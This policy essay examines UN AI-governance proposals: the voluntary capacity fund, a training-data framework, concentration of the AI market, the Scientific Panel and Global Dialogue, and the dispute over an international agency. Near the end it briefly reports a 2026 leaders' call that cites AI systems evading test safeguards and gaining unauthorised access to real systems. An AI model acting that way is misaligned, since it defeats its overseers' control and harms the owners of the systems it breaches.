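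The fund's most obvious risk is that nobody pays, since every contribution is voluntary. According to the advisory body's own research, the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports the development goals in general, had received only $83,155 from the private sector since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. Guterres suggested that large technology platforms might donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At those rates, the donations would have to cover $2 trillion to $10 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion. He took encouragement from a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments such as France's made that charge compulsory.

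The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a better precedent. It also depends on voluntary contributions, and it has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. It ties payments to results, which would be harder for an AI fund. Instead of people treated, an AI fund might have to count strategies written and officials trained, which a government can produce without making anyone better off. Guterres also suggested bonds like those that finance vaccines, which let a fund spend now what donors have promised to pay over 10 to 20 years. They would suit buildings and power lines better than chips, which would be obsolete long before the donors had finished paying.

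Money from other sources may arrive first. An African AI summit resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. Guterres warned in his plan that several such announcements had not clearly identified their funding sources. He added that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

Member states never agreed to create the UN fund. In the Global Digital Compact, they asked Guterres only for a list of voluntary financing options. The UN's *Objective 5.9*, an entry in its public tracker of the Compact, has submission of that list as the only milestone for this commitment and marks it as completed, so the UN could record the task as done before the fund existed.

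Guterres repeated his call for the fund at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, asking for $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The summit also asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. In its July *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre urged governments to establish the "proposed" fund. The fund was still a proposal, with the same target, when Guterres spoke to reporters in Bridgetown on 23 November, according to Verum Signal's fact-checking page *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026). Guterres, the fund's main advocate, leaves office at the end of December 2026.

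### A framework for training data

The data framework would provide rules and contracts rather than money. A UN agency, perhaps the commission that drafts model laws for international trade, would lead work on common definitions, standards for recording where training data came from, and model agreements for sharing data across borders. It would also encourage data trusts, in which people or organisations pool their data and appoint trustees to decide who may use it and on what terms. A group of hospitals could use a trust to let a company train a diagnostic model on their records without giving up their rights in them.

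None of this would have to be binding. The advisory body called the existing market a "wild west" in which companies take what data they can and hide it in opaque systems. A company that profits from such a market has little reason to adopt a voluntary contract. The body also conceded that few of the many earlier data-sharing proposals had produced results. A framework for exchanging data would not supply data that nobody has collected, such as soil measurements from regions without sensors.

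In July 2026 the South Centre proposed a stronger remedy. It asked governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how others mine their national data and share fairly in the benefits. This would address Aggarwal's complaint more directly than a model contract, but it would also make pooling data harder. The advisory body hoped to combine health and weather records from every country to predict how climate change spreads disease, and those records would be incomplete if some governments kept their data at home.

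Member states took up only part of the proposal. Through the Global Digital Compact, they created a working group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, but its remit is data governance in general rather than AI training data specifically. The South Centre was still asking for stronger governance of training data almost two years later.

### Concentration and dependence

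Some groups in the Global South think all three remedies address a symptom. During the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance argued in a joint statement that a few large companies, mostly from the United States and China, control the resources and the decisions. *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, describes their complaint of "AI extractivism", in which countries in the South supply the industry with labour, minerals and energy and receive little in return. The groups asked for accountability along the whole supply chain, public investment in computing power that anyone can use, and greater obligations for richer countries, as in climate agreements.

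The figures on market power support them. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, reported in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two-thirds of the global cloud market, and that Nvidia had 90 per cent of the GPU market in the third quarter of 2024. It added that such companies have reasons to cooperate with governments in large markets but much less need to do so with small countries. A Microsoft data centre in Nairobi running on Nvidia chips would improve Kenya's position in a ranking of compute by location but leave the country about as dependent on foreign companies as before.

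Guterres's plan might even deepen this dependence. For the poorest countries, it recommends a small amount of local computing power supplemented by cloud services, because these cost less at the start. Some of the fund's money would probably go to the largest cloud companies. The plan also invites companies to offer services at cost or below the market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". The experts already feared losing that talent. A ministry that builds its systems on discounted services may also find it expensive to leave when the discount ends.

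The advisory body argued that wider access to the means to build and test models would help address the concentration of power in a few companies. Shared public clusters and open models, which anyone can download and adapt, give a country some choice of supplier. But the body left competition law to national and regional authorities, and nothing in its three proposals would limit what a dominant company may charge or require it to keep serving a country. With at most $1 billion a year, the fund could offer an alternative for small local projects but could do little to change the market as a whole.

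The objection can also go too far. Breaking up Nvidia would not bring electricity to a village clinic, and poor infrastructure, which the experts rated the top barrier, is older than the AI industry. A country with no capacity of its own benefits from renting a working model, even from a powerful supplier, provided it can evaluate the model and switch to another. Skilled officials and local testing are therefore more valuable than their small cost suggests, and the proposed network and fund could plausibly provide both.

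In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, suggested a different kind of protection, in which governments could cut off a foreign model in an emergency. She said this power should be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reported. Her idea costs far less than a data centre and gives buyers leverage because the sale needs their consent. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a supplier that dislikes the condition can afford to lose the sale.

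## How a UN process would work alongside the G7, the OECD and the AI summits

A condition like Mottley's would have more influence if fifty small countries imposed it together, but first they would need somewhere to agree on it. Artigas wants the UN to give governments such a place without displacing the smaller groups that already make agreements about AI.

### The division of labour

She and Manyika described the arrangement in *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*, a 2024 essay for The Strategist, an Australian policy site. Regional organisations and other groups would keep leading their own efforts. The UN would add a scientific panel, a policy forum open to all, an exchange for technical standards, and a small AI office under the Secretary-General. The office would be a "central hub" linking these efforts, which the co-chairs expected to make cooperation cheaper.

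The final report describes the same plan in more detail. One diagram labels the UN an "enabling connector" and places it among the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the AI summits and the bodies that write technical standards. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence wanted the UN to lead in some areas, help with coordination in others and "step aside" elsewhere. It saw the UN forum as a stable place for discussion, "complementing a fluid process" of summits whose hosts and guests keep changing.

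The idea is sensible, since seven like-minded governments can agree on a text in months and the UN has nearly every government as a member. But it depends on the smaller groups bringing their plans to the UN while there is still time to change them, and then considering the response. The advisory body's plan doesn't require them to do either.

### How a safety threshold would pass through the UN

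The ministers in Seoul planned to identify risk thresholds. They could have agreed, for example, that a developer must add safeguards once a model gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon.

Under the advisory body's plan, the scientific panel would examine the evidence for this threshold. It would review published research on questions such as whether the usual tests measure real help to an amateur, and say where researchers agreed. It would not necessarily do its own research. The findings would go into an annual report, or a special report if the risk was new.

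Governments would then discuss the report at a policy dialogue, which the advisory body wanted to hold twice a year. A country that had not been in Seoul could ask whether the safeguards work in its languages. Governments could also volunteer information about serious incidents that their agencies had struggled to handle.

The standards exchange would list the threshold and its tests in a register, compare them with other standards and point out gaps. The advisory body counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards organisations by mid-2024, up from 32 in 2021, and found that basic terms such as "safety" had no agreed definition. The AI office would support all this work and keep a collection of national laws, so an official in Accra could see how other countries had written such a threshold into their rules.

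By the end, many more governments would understand the threshold and some would probably have improved it, but it would still be voluntary. The Seoul group would have chosen the risk and written the first draft, so it would keep most of the power to set the agenda, which TEDIC considers the real inequality.

### One minimum and many laws

On PBS, Sreenivasan asked Artigas whose law countries would follow on issues such as copyright and free speech. She answered that people often confuse ethics, regulation and governance. She uses "ethics" to mean how companies and governments ought to behave, and "governance" to mean the instruments that make them behave that way. These instruments include regulation, treaties, market incentives and oversight boards, she said.

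Under Artigas's plan, countries can govern AI together without passing the same laws, provided they share a minimum based on human rights and international law. For example, the hypothetical Seoul threshold could be a legal duty in Spain and a condition of government contracts in Kenya. The plan is compatible with the smaller groups because the EU can keep its AI Act without other countries having to copy it.

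The minimum may commit governments to less than it seems to, however. Nearly every government already accepts the UN Charter and at least some human rights treaties, but they disagree about what these require. Artigas said, for example, that the EU bans social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, while other parts of the world widely accept it. A technical minimum might be easier to agree on, because governments that disagree about surveillance still share an interest in knowing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

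### What member states created

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states agreed to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue on AI governance. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) noted in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, an essay for the Washington think tank Brookings, that the Compact sidestepped the plan's standards exchange and that the General Assembly did not support a UN-managed fund. They blamed competing views of the UN's role and tensions between the United States and China.

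Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, which took another eleven months. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies.

| What the advisory body proposed | What member states created |
|---|---|
| A panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | The Scientific Panel, with one annual report and optional thematic briefs |
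| A dialogue twice a year, including voluntary reports of serious incidents | The Global Dialogue, once a year for up to two days, with no mention of incidents |
| A standards exchange | A request that existing standards bodies work together |
| An AI office | Support for both bodies from existing UN staff and budgets |

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly asked for geographical balance but set no quota for any region. It required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the posts went to the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026)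 lists members from at least two of the 118 absent countries, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia and Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde. But with 40 places for 193 states, most countries have no national on the Panel.

The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments that a safeguard is failing but not which one to adopt instead. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Governments met in Geneva to discuss the report five days later, which left small ministries little time to form a view.

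The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries, so more than 80 of the 118 must have sent someone. El Salvador, one of the 118, also supplied a co-chair, Egriselda López, who served with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. In terms of attendance, the Dialogue largely filled the gap Artigas had complained of.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance gave each country very little time to speak. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* put attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. If the two days contained twelve hours of meetings and every delegation spoke, each would have had less than four and a half minutes, with no time left for companies or campaigners. The meeting produced a summary by the co-chairs, not a text negotiated by governments. According to the UN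 Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement. One was that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Artigas had been making this argument for more than two years. Governments now seem to accept it, but accepting it does not oblige them to do anything.

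Neither body may also deal with military AI, a subject the advisory body thought existing initiatives neglect. Travel funding for delegates from developing countries depends on donations. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, will have to consult governments on common priorities, which is the closest the process comes to negotiation. The General Assembly will review the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, and may then decide whether to keep either body.

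### Whether the smaller groups need the UN

Before the Geneva meeting, Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* described the Dialogue as a forum meant to connect existing initiatives. An agreement signed four months later suggests that the Dialogue does not yet do so. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. They promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced ("frontier") models and a public collection of results in a standard format. The advisory body had intended the standards exchange to do similar work.

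The signatories credited earlier work by the G7, the Seoul summit and the UN Security Council, but did not mention the UN's Scientific Panel or Global Dialogue. This is weak evidence, because it is one omission and the two UN bodies were only months old. Still, if those bodies were already connecting the various efforts, the signatories ought to have mentioned them in a text about shared evaluation. The nine governments included Sierra Leone and Bahrain, both among the 118, so small groups can include outsiders without the UN's help, but the groups decide which outsiders to include.

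Kerry and colleagues consider this kind of arrangement the best available. They argue that AI changes too quickly for a central system, and that many overlapping groups can try different approaches and keep working when one fails. Their main example is the Hiroshima process. Its friends group grew to 49 governments outside the G7, and the OECD built a system through which companies report on how they apply the code of conduct. The example is a good one, although Andrew Wyckoff, one of the four authors, was not a neutral observer, since he used to direct the OECD's work on science and technology.

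Most of their argument is compatible with Artigas's position. They oppose a central regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both suggested, but she opposes one too. They also give the UN a "vital organizing function" in spreading access to AI. They disagree with her about overlap, which the advisory body treats as a defect and they treat as useful experiment. The Hiroshima process suggests they are right on this point, since its code spread without a central hub. But they also observe that AI governance has developed where the infrastructure and investment are, and that Africa has very little of either. A network that expands from its richest members will reach Africa last, which is a good reason to have at least one forum that includes everyone from the start.

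The American position is a more serious problem for her plan. In 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI but preferred to work through companies and other partners, while China wanted the UN to have a "central and coordinating role". American policy hardened under President Trump. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The advisory body had kept its proposals light partly because it knew how hard it is to build large institutions. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, still objected to a panel that can only write reports.

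The Panel may also duplicate some of the work of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That report comes from a project that the British government started at Bletchley Park, and it too is a regular review of the research by experts from many countries. Bengio, who chairs it, also leads the Panel. The advisory body knew of the project and wanted the UN panel to build on it. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel must also assess opportunities and social effects. The Panel is most useful where the report covers little, for example on crop models for West Africa. It will mostly review the same papers on the dangers of frontier models, so governments should not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

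The UN is also slow. The Bletchley project published an interim report about six months after the summit, and the G7 finished its code of conduct five months after it started. The Scientific Panel's preliminary report came 21 months after member states agreed to create the Panel. Some of the delay came from setting up a new body, and later reports should come faster. Not everything needs to be fast, either. Training officials takes years in any case, and a principle that 193 states negotiate slowly may last longer than one that seven states write in a few months.

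If a model caused serious harm across borders in the autumn of 2026, the Global Dialogue could not discuss it until its next meeting, the following May. The Security Council can meet within hours, and it discussed AI on 23 September 2026, but it has only fifteen members, five of them with vetoes. The advisory body had suggested a group of states smaller than the full Dialogue, balanced by region and with rotating membership, for more focused discussions, but member states did not take up the idea. Such a group could have met more often while still guaranteeing seats for Africa and Latin America.

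### The dispute over an agency

Artigas explained her opposition to a new agency at a business conference in New York in November 2024. She said that many groups, treaties and guidelines already shape how UN members should approach AI, and that a new body would require a huge reorganisation (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency*). She pointed to the Geneva Convention for defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property.

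These examples are reasonable, but they leave out the hardest case, which is safety. The laws of war restrict what an army may do with AI but do not cover how a company should test a civilian model before release. Seven weeks earlier, Artigas had told PBS that the world had no multilateral platform for cooperation on safety. By her own account, then, existing institutions do not cover the subject for which people most often want an agency.

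The advisory body gave the better reason that, according to its consultations, monitoring and enforcement would probably first need treaty obligations, since inspectors would otherwise have no rules to enforce. But it also wrote that AI might need "more resources and more authority", including powers of verification and enforcement, if the risks became more acute.

Some governments now seem to think that this time is near. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers cited recent cases of AI systems evading test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. They called for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses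 a capability threshold. The Finnish list had 20 countries and the European Commission, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the number of countries was 21 a day later.

Seven countries on the Finnish list belong to the Global South, as the UN loosely uses the term: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Several of these are rich, none is in Latin America, and only Bahrain and Kazakhstan were among the 118 countries. Still, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa endorsed a stronger institution than the one Artigas had defended, as did Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister in whose government she had served.

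The call does not flatly contradict the final report, which anticipated that the balance might change. It is harder to reconcile with what she said in New York, because greater risks do not make a reorganisation any easier. For poorer countries, an agency could be worth the trouble. Kenya can speak for a few minutes a year at the Global Dialogue, but an agency with verification powers could give it test results that companies now share mainly with a few rich governments. The lack of a treaty need not rule out an agency. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the treaty that gave it most of its inspection work came into force thirteen years later.

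The IAEA had the United States and the Soviet Union as members from the start, but neither the United States nor China signed the September call. Britain, France, India and Japan had not signed either when Stanciuc reported on it. An agency without the two largest AI powers would have very few frontier models to inspect.
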